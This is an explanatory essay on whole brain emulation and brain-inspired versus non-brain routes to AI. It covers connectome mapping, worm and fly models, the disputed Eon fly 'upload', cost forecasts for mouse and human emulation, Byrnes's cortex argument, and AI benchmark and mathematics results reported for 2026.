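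Engineers who borrow a general principle need the least data, since they can judge the result by how well it works rather than how closely it matches the brain. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* calls DeepMind's 2013 Atari-playing program perhaps the high point of this approach. The program replayed stored experiences, as the hippocampus does, and learned from errors in its predictions of reward, which resemble the signals of some dopamine neurons.

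### From a living brain to a running model

An emulation project has to map the wiring, record the living brain's activity, fit a model to both, and give the model a body. If all the data come from one animal, recording has to come first because mapping destroys the brain.

To make the map, technicians chemically fix the brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software traces the neurons from slice to slice, and people then proofread the result, usually to fix places where the software split one neuron into several or merged two into one. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) gives a proofreading time of 20 to 30 minutes for a fruit fly neuron and 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron, which is bigger and has more branches. The total cost per neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm map to about $100 in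 recent projects on small animals.

Researchers usually record many neurons at once with calcium imaging. They engineer neurons to make a protein that glows when calcium enters the cell, as it does during a spike, and film the glow through a microscope. They often get only 1 to 30 images a second, too few to separate spikes that come milliseconds apart. Electrodes are fast enough, but typically record only hundreds to a few thousand neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues found no experiment that had recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once. The closest covered about 80 percent of the brain of a larval zebrafish.

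The model is a set of equations with adjustable numbers, such as the voltage at which a neuron fires and how quickly it recovers. Fitting means changing these numbers until the model neurons behave like the recorded ones. By Schons's count, even a simple model neuron has 100 to 10,000 adjustable numbers, and many combinations can reproduce the same recording. Switching chosen neurons on or off can rule out more wrong combinations than only recording them.

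A simulated body then turns the motor neurons' output into movement and sends back what the senses would detect. Without a body, researchers can test how the model responds to artificial inputs but not how it behaves.

Data that combine wiring and activity from one animal are rare. Researchers at Harvard, the Janelia Research Campus and Google filmed 70,000 neurons in one larval zebrafish and then scanned the same brain with an electron microscope. The project has cost more than $10 million since 2019.

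### What the roundworm's map leaves out

In 1986 John White and colleagues published the wiring of *C. elegans*, a roundworm one millimetre long with 302 neurons. They pieced it together from five worms and found about 5,000 chemical synapses and about 600 gap junctions, which connect cells electrically. Forty years later, no one has built a faithful simulation of the worm.

An essay in Asterisk describes a 2004 model of the worm from Hiroshima University that responded to a virtual poke on the head but did little else. The team didn't know the neurons' electrical properties, so it used machine learning to find values that gave the right response. OpenWorm, a volunteer project, began work on a simulation of the complete worm in 2011. That year, David Dalrymple, who was starting a parallel project at MIT, wrote that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if the problem were still open in 2020.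 He dropped the project in 2012, and OpenWorm has made little progress towards a whole-brain simulation in the past decade.

A connectome, or wiring map, shows which neurons touch and how many synapses they share. It doesn't show how strong each synapse is, and two synapses that look alike may have very different effects. It also doesn't give a neuron's time constants. OpenWorm had electrical measurements for only a few of the worm's ion channels and had to borrow other values from related channels in other species.

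Neurons also send many signals outside the wiring by releasing small proteins called neuropeptides, which can drift to cells the neurons don't touch. Researchers have matched 461 pairs of worm neuropeptides and receptors. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons one at a time while filming the others, and measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs. The signals often differed from what the wiring map predicted, partly because of this chemical signaling outside the synapses.

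The map also leaves out the learning rules. A real worm can learn to seek a smell it associates with food, but a model with fixed connections will always respond the same way. BAAIWorm, a 2024 model that combines a brain, a body and an environment, reproduces the worm's zigzag crawl with fixed connections. Another group did not model the biology and instead trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms. These networks could predict the worms' brain activity for up to about 20 seconds.

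The worm is strong evidence that wiring alone is not enough, but weaker evidence that emulation is impossible. It is surprisingly hard to study because its neurons are difficult to track as it bends and twists, and few of them seem to fire spikes. One of the largest data sets covers about 150 neurons in 60 worms, each filmed at 1.7 images a second for 16 minutes, less than a thousandth of its two-week life. The Asterisk essay argues that faster microscopes and recordings from thousands of worms could supply the missing numbers.

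### Fly brains, real and advertised

The fruit fly has several hundred times as many neurons, yet a very crude model of its brain works better than one might expect. Shiu and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, used a map of the fly's central brain with more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synaptic connections. Each model neuron adds up its inputs, slowly leaks charge, and fires when its voltage reaches a threshold. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explains how the team filled in the numbers that the map lacks. Every neuron got the same threshold, time constant and delay, and the strength of each connection followed one rule:

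effect of neuron *j* on neuron *i* = *c* × *A*ᵢⱼ

Here *A*ᵢⱼ is the number of synapses from *j* to *i*, with a minus sign if *j* inhibits other cells, and *c* is a single constant for the whole brain, which the team found by trial and error. The model therefore gives ten synapses ten times the effect of one, even if that isn't true in a real fly.

When the team activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the activity spread to the neurons that extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. The model also correctly predicted which neurons a real fly needs for this response, and it reproduced part of the circuit for grooming. The team could adjust only one constant for all 50 million connections, so they had little room to tune the model to give these results.

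The success may not carry over to mammals. Mineault points out that fly brains are very similar from one fly to the next, and that their wiring determines much of what they do. The fly's internal compass, for example, is a physical ring of neurons, and activity moves around it as the fly turns. In the mammalian cortex, much more depends on what the animal has learned. The model also covers little of the fly's behavior. Schons notes that most of the virtual brain was silent during the feeding test, and the model does not fly, court or learn.

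In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems, where Philip Shiu is head of engineering, announced that it had "uploaded" a fly. Its video shows a simulated insect walking, rubbing its front legs together and drinking. Eon had connected Shiu's brain model to NeuroMechFly, an existing simulation of the fly's body. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* reports that Eon co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross attributed the behaviour to "the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics".

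That is hard to check. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that Eon published the code for the brain model, which was already public, but not the code linking the brain to the body. According to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Eon joined the parts with deep reinforcement learning, training networks by trial and error until the fly walked properly. Srinivas Turaga of Janelia told The Transmitter that any random network might produce a walking fly if connected this way. Shiu conceded that the result was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and suggested calling it a digital twin or an embodied model.

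Two weeks after the announcement, Bing Wen Brunton and colleagues at the University of Washington answered it with *The digital sphinx*. They fed a fly's sensory signals into a model of a worm's 302 neurons and trained a separate network to turn the model's output into movements of the fly's legs. The fly walked realistically, but all the learning took place outside the worm model, so realistic walking does not prove that the brain model is the right one.

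Brunton and colleagues wrote that a random network would have done equally well in the sphinx, but they didn't test one. A reviewer asked them to try random and shuffled wiring. Another reviewer pointed out that worm circuits naturally produce rhythms, which are useful for walking. The same approach might fail at a task such as navigating by sight.

In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a better map, which covers a male fly's complete central nervous system and was made with Janelia and other partners. It has more than 166,000 neurons and about 125 million connections, and includes the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Modellers who have only a map of the brain must guess how its commands become movements, but the new map includes the wiring that carries those commands to the body. Local circuits also matter for behaviour, according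 to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*, which covers another map of the fly's brain and nerve cord, published in *Nature* in June.

Within days of the September release, programmers had the fly "playing" video games. *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain* (Leong, 2026) describes a version of Doom in which each frame stimulates the fly's sensory neurons and the resulting activity moves the player. When the player takes damage, two dopamine neurons get a pulse meant as punishment.

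Mineault looked at the demonstrations whose source code was available and found that most don't run a full loop from sensation to movement. The maker of the one that plays the rhythm game Beat Saber said it was overtrained on one song and couldn't play others. The program barely uses its visual input. Other programmers trained a flexible network on top of the fly's wiring, or used training to adjust the wiring itself. Their programs may play well, but the connectome contributes little to their performance. Mineault still welcomes the public interest, and regards a working loop through an intact connectome as an unsolved research problem.

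### What a mouse or a human would cost

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, estimated the cost of mapping the 70 million neurons of a mouse brain. Imaging would take 20 electron microscopes about five years and cost $200–300 million. Proofreading would cost another $7–21 billion, and the whole project could last 17 years. Schons now thinks about $100 million and five years could be enough.

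Most of the difference is in proofreading. Google's PATHFINDER software, trained on thousands of neurons that people had checked, rejects joins that don't look like real neurons. Schons credits it with an 80-fold reduction in human proofreading:

$7–21 billion ÷ 80 ≈ $90–260 million

With electron microscopes, the total would still be about $290–560 million. Reaching $100 million would therefore also require cheaper imaging, and probably even less human checking. Expansion microscopy may make imaging cheaper by swelling the tissue to about twenty times its normal size, so that synapses are visible under ordinary light microscopes. Protein barcodes from the non-profit E11 Bio, which give neurons different colour combinations, could also make proofreading easier. Nobody has yet mapped a whole mouse brain with these methods. Elsewhere in the essay, Schons estimates that the first mouse map will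 cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, which fits the arithmetic better.

Recording neural activity is further behind. The best experiments film about a million mouse neurons 20 times a second, or 20 million measurements a second. Measuring all 70 million neurons in a mouse brain 200 times a second would take 14 billion, or 700 times as many. The summary *State of Brain Emulation 2025* estimates that recording capacity has grown about fivefold per decade since the 1980s. At that rate, a 700-fold increase would take about 41 years. Zanichelli and colleagues find faster growth since 2008, about a hundredfold in 17 years, which would shorten this to 24 years. But light from current microscopes penetrates less than a millimetre into the brain, so the trend may not continue that long. Schons expects researchers to infer much of the activity in large brains from their structure and molecules,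 but calls this approach speculative.

Estimates for a human brain depend even more on equipment that doesn't exist yet. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* calculates that imaging one with electron microscopes would take about 190,000 machine-years and cost around $100 billion. Today's best expansion method would take about 900,000 machine-years. A faster type of light microscope could reduce that to 16,000, but its images aren't sharp enough yet. If they were, 16,000 of these microscopes could image the brain in a year, and they would cost $4 billion at $250,000 each.

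| Goal | Cost | Time | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse map (2023 estimate) | $7–21 billion | up to 17 years | people do the proofreading |
| Mouse map (2026 estimate) | about $100 million | about 5 years | software does most proofreading, and imaging gets cheaper |
| Mouse emulation | about $1 billion | 2030s | emulation of a small brain succeeds first |
| Human map | about $100 billion | not given | 1,000 times the cost of a mouse, at current equipment prices |
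| Human scan | $4 billion for microscopes | 1 year | fast light microscopes become sharp enough |
| Human emulation | tens of billions | late 2040s | emulation of a small brain succeeds first |

Both emulation estimates come from Schons, who describes them as optimistic. The costs could easily be ten times higher, and the mouse emulation could take ten years longer. The human emulation could take 20 to 50 years longer, which would move it to the end of the century.

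The need to model learning could make even that estimate too early. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* points out that most such estimates assume fixed connections. An emulation with fixed connections might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it couldn't form new memories. To find the learning rules, researchers would have to grow neurons, stimulate them and measure how they change. A million measurements would cost about $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5–10 billion, and nobody knows how many measurements researchers would need.

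Advanced AI might shorten the work, although Schons doubts that it would help much with the slow physical steps. The 2026 analysis estimates 3 to 12 months for the learning rules, 2 to 4 months for tests on mice and 2 to 4 months for the human scan. These stages mostly have to happen in sequence, so the total is 7 to 20 months even with superhuman AI. On this view, emulation could come soon after such AI but is very unlikely to come before it.

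Schons expects the first human emulation to be a generic brain assembled from many people's data, without anyone's memories, so it probably won't resemble Bostrom's example of a copied mind that writes a thesis in an afternoon. Each emulation would occupy an estimated 10,000 to 40,000 H100 GPUs and cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour to run, according to the 2026 analysis.

### Earlier promises

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected supercomputers to match the brain by about 2010 and scientists to have effective software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s. They would build the models by scanning and reverse-engineering the brain region by region. The hardware arrived about when he predicted. He estimated that matching the brain would take 10¹⁶ calculations a second, and Japan's K computer reached that speed in 2011.

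The software forecast assumed that knowledge of the brain would grow just as quickly. Kurzweil often said that the amount of brain data was doubling every year, which is about 1,000-fold growth in a decade. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* estimates fivefold growth, which is 200 times less. By 2025 the largest piece of human brain that anyone had mapped down to its synapses was about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole. Proofreaders had finished only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Powerful AI arrived around the time Kurzweil expected, but its developers hadn't reverse-engineered the brain.

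The neuroscientist Henry Markram started the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland in 2005 to build a digital rodent brain, and in a 2009 lecture he promised a simulated human brain within ten years, according to Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*. In a 2012 article, he wrote that digital brains might be possible by 2020. The European Union then backed the Human Brain Project, which had a budget of about €1 billion over ten years. The project aimed to simulate the brain at every scale, according to Scientific American's *Big Neuroscience*.

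In 2015, Blue Brain produced its best-known result, a detailed model of about 31,000 neurons in a small piece of rat cortex. A human brain has almost three million times as many. The model's wiring was reconstructed statistically rather than mapped from a real rat's connections. In 2014, hundreds of neuroscientists protested against the Human Brain Project's direction, and the project moved towards shared databases and computing tools before it ended in 2023. Schons (2025), in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, credits the work with useful tools and data but says that several of the original goals proved harder to reach than expected.

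The Human Brain Project's budget was about what Schons now expects a mouse emulation to cost. Markram's projects had enough computing power to simulate a great deal of detail, but not enough data to know whether it was right. The newer plans are more credible mainly because they start with small brains and spend much of the money on measurement.

### A shortcut through the learning algorithm

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, thinks people can build a machine that learns like a brain without emulating one. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) starts with the cortex, which has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers. The cortex looks much the same everywhere and, on this view, starts out with nothing learned. The same kind of tissue learns to see, speak and do mathematics. Its design fits in the genome and has changed little since humans and chimpanzees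 diverged, yet people have used it to invent farming, computers and rockets. Byrnes concludes that there is a fairly simple general learning algorithm that nobody has found yet, since anyone with a complete theory of the cortex could turn it into a program that does what people do.

Byrnes divides the brain into this learning system and a steering system, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, which supplies inborn drives and rewards. *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* cites some evidence for the division, a 2023 study which found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. One would expect this if evolution wrote detailed instructions for the rewards and left the cortex to learn the rest. But according to the article, nobody has fully worked out or tested the proposed links between the two systems.

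The numbers Byrnes attaches to the argument are much more extreme than the argument itself. He guesses that a machine with human ability and speed would need about one gaming GPU, even for training, and 1,000 times less training compute than language models used in 2022. Google's PaLM, a large model from that year, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A thousandth of that is 2.5 × 10²¹, and an RTX 5090 at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s could do it in

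2.5 × 10²¹ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 290 days

So the two guesses are consistent, but they require a very efficient learner. A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would use up the same computing budget in 29 days, and one running at 10¹³ FLOP/s would take about eight years. For both guesses to hold, either the brain's work must need very little computing, near the bottom of Carlsmith's range, or the machine must learn from much less experience than a child does.

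Others expect computers to be less efficient than brains. *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* explains that the forecaster Ajeya Cotra multiplied her estimate of the computing a brain does while growing up by a factor centred on 1,000. The cortex can't settle this disagreement, because it shows that a learning algorithm exists but not how efficiently a chip could run it.

Byrnes also expects very little work, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years, between the first impressive results and superintelligence. An obvious objection is that someone would already have found such a powerful method. Byrnes accepts that such sudden leaps are rare in valuable technologies, but replies that some simple ideas take a long time to find, such as putting wheels on suitcases. He also cites the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem that no one had solved despite a million-dollar prize, and argues that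 a proof that takes a long time to find may still look simple afterwards.

Language models might also find the new method themselves, and its discovery would then be one more step in a gradual process of AI improving AI. Byrnes expects them only to help with the search, and answers that the new method would be dangerous whoever found it. But if strong AI systems are already widespread by then, the new method may not have the huge lead over everything else that he predicts.

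Another weakness of the 30 person-year estimate is that a correct copy of the cortex's algorithm could look unimpressive until someone gave it suitable rewards, a rich environment and a culture to learn from. People with nearly the same brains as ours lived for tens of thousands of years without science, and a modern child needs many years of teaching to use it. If a correct copy can look unimpressive at first, the failure of today's cortex models is weaker evidence that all the theories are wrong, and a developer with the right theory might still have years of work ahead. Byrnes's argument makes it plausible that a brain-like learner could be built with relatively little work, but it doesn't give much reason to trust the specific numbers.

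### How to tell progress from display

The quickest test of a supposed brain copy is to scramble its wiring. If a simulated fly walks just as well with its connections shuffled, the wiring map contributed nothing to the walking. It also matters how many parameters the developers trained, and on what. Shiu and colleagues adjusted one constant and then compared their model with real neurons, whereas if a network was trained to walk, its walking isn't evidence that it copies a brain.

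The number of neurons in a simulation is a poor guide to progress. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China simulated all 86 billion neurons of a human brain on 14,000 GPUs. They inferred the wiring from an MRI scan, which is far too coarse to show single cells, and gave each neuron about 600 synapses, at most a fifth to a tenth of the real number. A faithful simulation of a worm would be a bigger advance. It would have to respond correctly to pokes and lights that its builders hadn't used to fit the model, keep behaving like a worm for hours, and learn from experience as a worm does.

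Several dates will help test the current forecasts. The US National Institutes of Health has a programme to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (2026) reports that full fly and zebrafish emulations could arrive between 2029 and 2034. Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain by about March 2028. Unless mapping speeds up greatly, most of the wiring in that emulation would have to be guesswork.

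Finding the brain's learning algorithm doesn't depend on a complete map, so none of these milestones would show whether someone is close to it. Evidence that someone is close would be a small program that starts with no training, learns many unrelated skills from about as much experience as a person gets, and beats established methods on the same hardware. If Byrnes is right that little work would remain at that point, forecasters would have very little time to act on the evidence.

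## Finding the software without copying the brain

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with the company's language model, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, Byrnes's example of a long-unsolved problem. Language models are not copies of a brain, and only some of their parts came from studying one. Long before they existed, people argued from the history of flight, evolution and the record of AI research that building intelligence without copying the brain would work.

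### Aircraft and birds

Aircraft fly without feathers or flapping wings, so perhaps machines can think without neurons. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig point out in their standard AI textbook that aeronautical engineers don't try to build machines that pigeons would mistake for other pigeons.

A bird's wing provides both lift and thrust. In 1799 the English engineer George Cayley sketched a machine that separated the two, with a fixed wing for lift and another mechanism for thrust, and aeroplanes still work this way. But aviation pioneers also borrowed from birds. Otto Lilienthal studied storks before choosing curved wings for his gliders, and the Wright brothers kept their aircraft level by twisting its wing tips, as Wilbur had seen buzzards do.

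The Wrights could also put small wings in a wind tunnel and measure the lift. Nobody has an equation for intelligence, so nobody can say in advance which features of a brain are essential, like the curve of a wing, and which are incidental, like the feathers. The analogy shows that engineers sometimes don't need to copy nature, but it can't show that a second design for intelligence exists.

Birds remain ahead of airliners in some ways. In 2022 a young bar-tailed godwit flew 13,560 kilometres from Alaska to Tasmania in 11 days without stopping to eat, and many birds can land on a branch, which no airliner can do. A machine may far surpass the natural version at one task and still be worse at others.

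### What evolution's success proves

The philosopher David Chalmers made a more general argument in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. People can plan, keep what works and skip dead ends, so they should be able to produce intelligence too, and much faster. Chalmers acknowledged that someone could object that evolution needed enormous luck.

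Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom discuss that possibility in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). Suppose that intelligent life arises on only one planet in 10²⁰. Everyone who wonders how hard intelligence is to evolve still lives on one of those planets and sees that evolution succeeded there. They would see the same thing if intelligence were easy to evolve, so they may not be able to tell which is true from that observation alone.

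Some philosophers hold that people should favour hypotheses under which more observers exist, which would make our existence evidence that intelligence evolves easily. Others reject this rule, and for them Chalmers's argument needs other evidence. Shulman and Bostrom looked for it in species outside the human line. Octopuses and crows solve problems well, and the last common ancestor of octopuses and people was a simple animal that lived more than 500 million years ago. This suggests that at least the later steps in the evolution of intelligence were not flukes, but it is weaker evidence about the earlier steps, which all these animals share.

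Even if intelligence did evolve easily, repeating the process on a computer would be hopeless. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that about 10²⁵ neurons are alive at any time, mostly in small animals. A very simple model neuron takes about 1,000 FLOP/s. To run a billion years of evolution in one year, a computer would need

10²⁵ × 10³ × 10⁹ = 10³⁷ FLOP/s

That is about 700 trillion times the capacity of all the world's AI chips in January 2026. The argument therefore depends on how much of this work directed search can skip, and Chalmers gave no figure for it.

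Results from AI itself are better evidence because observer selection doesn't affect them. People would still have been here to see the results if language models had failed.

### The bitter lesson

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton described a recurring pattern in 70 years of AI research. Researchers built their own understanding of a problem into a program, which improved for a while and then stalled. A simpler method that could use more computing power then overtook it. In chess, massive search beat programs full of human strategy. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat hand-written knowledge of words and the vocal tract. Sutton concluded that search and learning win in the long run because they keep improving as computing gets cheaper.

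The lesson counts against both copying the brain and writing down chess strategy, because both build in someone's idea of how a mind works. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days that the successful methods also contain plenty of human design. His example was the convolutional network, whose designers build in the assumption that an object looks the same wherever it appears in a picture.

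In 2020, Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google tested almost exactly this. They removed most of that built-in structure and applied a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, to small patches of each image. After training on 1.3 million images, it did somewhat worse than a convolutional network of similar size. After training on 300 million, it did as well or better, which suggests that enough data could replace the built-in assumption about pictures.

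Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), took the opposite approach and built a program with no neural network, guided by ideas from cognitive science. They tested it on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, and it solved 13.33 percent of the public ones for $0.000035 each. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scores 95.8 percent, according to the leaderboard of ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark. So Sutton is right about which approach scores highest, but a program with built-in knowledge can still solve some of the puzzles for very little money.

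### Which parts of AI came from the brain

*NeuroAI and Beyond* (Zador, Fellous and colleagues, 2026), a review that grew out of a research workshop, traces the major leaps in AI to neuroscience. It makes a good case for the older ones. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the neuron as a logic gate in 1943, and Frank Rosenblatt turned the idea into a machine that could learn. An artificial neuron still multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple rule to the total. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the cat's visual cortex that respond to edges, and others that respond to the same edge in slightly different places. Kunihiko Fukushima built a network with layers modelled on both types of cell in 1980, and Yann LeCun developed it into the modern convolutional network.

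The history of reward learning is more mixed. Sutton and Andrew Barto developed their method in the 1980s, partly from theories of how animals learn. Like the later Atari program, it learned from errors in predicted reward. Neuroscientists did not recognise the same signal in dopamine neurons until the 1990s. Zador and colleagues also mention a newer version that predicts a range of possible rewards instead of an average. But AI researchers published that method in 2017, and evidence that dopamine neurons do something similar came in 2020.

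They also credit the brain with attention, the central operation of a transformer, but the case for this is weak. Dzmitry Bahdanau, who introduced the operation with colleagues in 2014, wanted a translation program to be able to look back at any word of the original sentence. In an email that Andrej Karpathy published ten years later, Bahdanau said he was inspired by school translation exercises, in which the eyes move back and forth between two texts. Yoshua Bengio suggested the name "attention" late in the writing of the paper. The operation also works differently from attention in the cortex, which Zador and colleagues describe as a way to direct limited resources to what matters. A standard transformer compares each token with every earlier one, so long texts take a lot of computation.

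Two other essential parts came from mathematics and engineering. The first is backpropagation, which trains nearly all neural networks. It uses calculus to work backwards through the layers from the error in the output and find how much each weight contributed. The error signals travel back through the same weights that carried the data forward. Real synapses carry signals one way, and Francis Crick objected in 1989 that nobody had seen the brain do anything like this. Some neuroscientists think the brain uses a rough approximation. The second part, training a model to predict the next token, goes back to Claude Shannon, who in the late 1940s measured how well the next letter in English text can be predicted from the letters before it.

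Little in a current language model comes from biology except a very simplified model of the neuron from the 1940s and, often, some reward learning late in training.

### How far this route had come by December 2026

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games with no instructions, so a player has to work out both the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 7.78 percent in July 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that its successor scored 62.7 percent in September on the standard setup, where a model carries forward only the notes it writes. Astra scored 99.9 percent with the provider adapter, a second setup that also preserves the model's internal reasoning from one move to the next. It needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of the levels.

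Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports the latest results for both setups.

| Model | Standard setup | With provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest standard score, 81.2 percent. The organisers told Live Science that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence, because the games, unlike the real world, are closed and deterministic.

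FrontierMath, a benchmark from Epoch AI, consists of very difficult mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent in September on the revised version of the benchmark's hardest tier. When the tier launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5 percent.

By then AI systems were also solving problems whose answers nobody knew. On September 8 an internal OpenAI model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids, can break down, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. Quanta Magazine describes this as a tiny part of the fluid beginning to flow infinitely fast. The proof came with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A study by Anders Hansen and colleagues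 found that the Lean code and the written paper don't match, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

The test conditions are clearest for the results OpenAI released on October 6. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Math from OpenAI*, reports that one model tried about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt, and used an average of three hours of computing per solution. The release contained 372 groups of related results, about one for every 11 problems tried. One result was on the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find approximate answers to optimisation problems. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, wrote the next day that this result had a Lean certificate but apparently no human understood it yet. On October 26 OpenAI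 released a proof of the Kakeya conjecture, about turning a needle in as little space as possible, and a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely assumed limit on how fast algorithms can solve certain problems.

Alpöge's work on the Riemann hypothesis involved much more human direction. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* describes about six weeks in which Alpöge pointed Claude towards promising approaches and Claude developed the arguments, increasingly without him. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in a joint statement the next day, after establishing that the hypothesis was stated correctly, dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that the code proves that exact statement, and several independent checkers had accepted the proof. Three days after Alpöge's release, Anthropic and OpenAI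 each published a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, notes that the two proofs give different lower bounds.

These results refute the view that only a brain-like system could do research at this level. They don't show how much new theory the models invent. The mathematician Jonathan Keating told the Hindustan Times that OpenAI's earlier proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis mostly combined familiar ideas, while Claude's seems to use "completely different ingredients". Mathematics also suits these systems unusually well because a computer can easily check a proof as often as needed, whereas a household robot has no similar way to check its work.

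### Words heard and tokens read

A child hears roughly 2 to 7 million words a year, according to the organisers of BabyLM, a contest to train language models on a child-sized amount of text. By age 20 that makes 40 to 140 million. An hour of reading a day from age eight, at 238 words a minute, adds about 60 million. A middling total of 150 million words is about 200 million tokens. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion:

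15,000,000,000,000 ÷ 200,000,000 = 75,000

Training the model took 75,000 times as much language as a 20-year-old has heard or read. But the model learned far more facts than any 20-year-old knows, so the ratio overstates the gap in learning ability. The ratio also counts only language, which leaves out most of what a child learns from.

LeCun has estimated what the eyes contribute. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If each of the two million fibres in the optic nerves carries one byte a second, the total is

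2,000,000 × 16,000 × 3,600 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

Llama's 15 trillion tokens, at about four bytes each, come to 6 × 10¹³ bytes, so by this count the model has had half as much data as the child. But much of what the eyes send is repetitive, and people blind from birth learn to speak and reason without any of it, so vision cannot explain most of the difference.

Evolution also gives the child a head start, but a limited one, because the genome holds only 750 megabytes, an 80,000th of Llama's training text. That is too little to store what a model learns but enough for a good learning rule and a useful initial layout. Zador and colleagues point out that engineers usually start a network with random weights, while an animal starts with structures such as edge detectors. A fair comparison might treat a model's training as a replacement for both evolution and childhood. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3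 fit this view, since after training it learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people.

### Learning on the job, energy and physical skill

Most deployed models stop learning when training ends. Zador and colleagues contrast them with a physician, who improves with every patient. A model can look things up or hold a long text in its context, but its weights stay the same, and updating them on new material can damage older knowledge. In the brain, the hippocampus stores single episodes quickly, and the cortex slowly learns general patterns from them, partly through replay during sleep. The brain can therefore learn new things without overwriting old ones. On ARC-AGI-3, the better memory provided by the provider adapter raises GPT-6.2 Astra's score by about 30 points, but that memory helps only within the current game.

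Models already use less energy per word than a speaker's brain, so the energy gap is in training. Zador and colleagues estimate that training a frontier language model takes about 50 gigawatt-hours, enough to run a 20-watt brain for 285,000 years. They attribute this energy use to hardware that moves data between separate memory and processors, and to networks that keep nearly every part active at every step, while most of the brain's neurons are silent at any moment.

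The gap is easy to see in physical skill. In *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, Laurente-Ticong describes a November 2026 test in which nine leading language models wrote code to control a simulated humanoid. All nine could steer it around a warehouse, but none got any laundry into a washing machine, and they racked five dishes in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher. The main problem was grasping. According to Zador and colleagues, a human fingertip has about 240 touch sensors per square centimetre, whereas the simulated robot relied on a camera in its head.

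The benchmark understates what robots can do, because it tests general language models and not controllers trained for movement. Learned controllers already walk over natural terrain and race drones at champion level. Some of the gap comes from ordinary engineering. In a separate test with real robotic arms, better control software raised Astra's success at standing bottles upright from 5 attempts in 10 to all 10, and cut the median time from 16.6 minutes to 4, without any change to the model.

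### Do the remaining gaps need ideas from the brain?

Zador and colleagues argue that they do, or at least that the brain is the best place to look. In their view, the gaps come from the design of current systems, so more computing power alone is unlikely to close them. Animals have already solved each problem. One of their examples is the reflex that keeps the eyes steady when the head moves. It responds in about 10 milliseconds, too fast for the cortex to be involved. When someone gets new glasses, the cerebellum slowly corrects the reflex over hours or days, then transfers the new setting to a faster circuit. A robot could use the same division between slow learning and fast action.

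Dosovitskiy's experiment gives this side some indirect support. An idea from the visual cortex helped when images were scarce but stopped helping when they were plentiful. If ideas from the brain are still useful, they should be most useful for touch and movement, where data are harder to collect than text.

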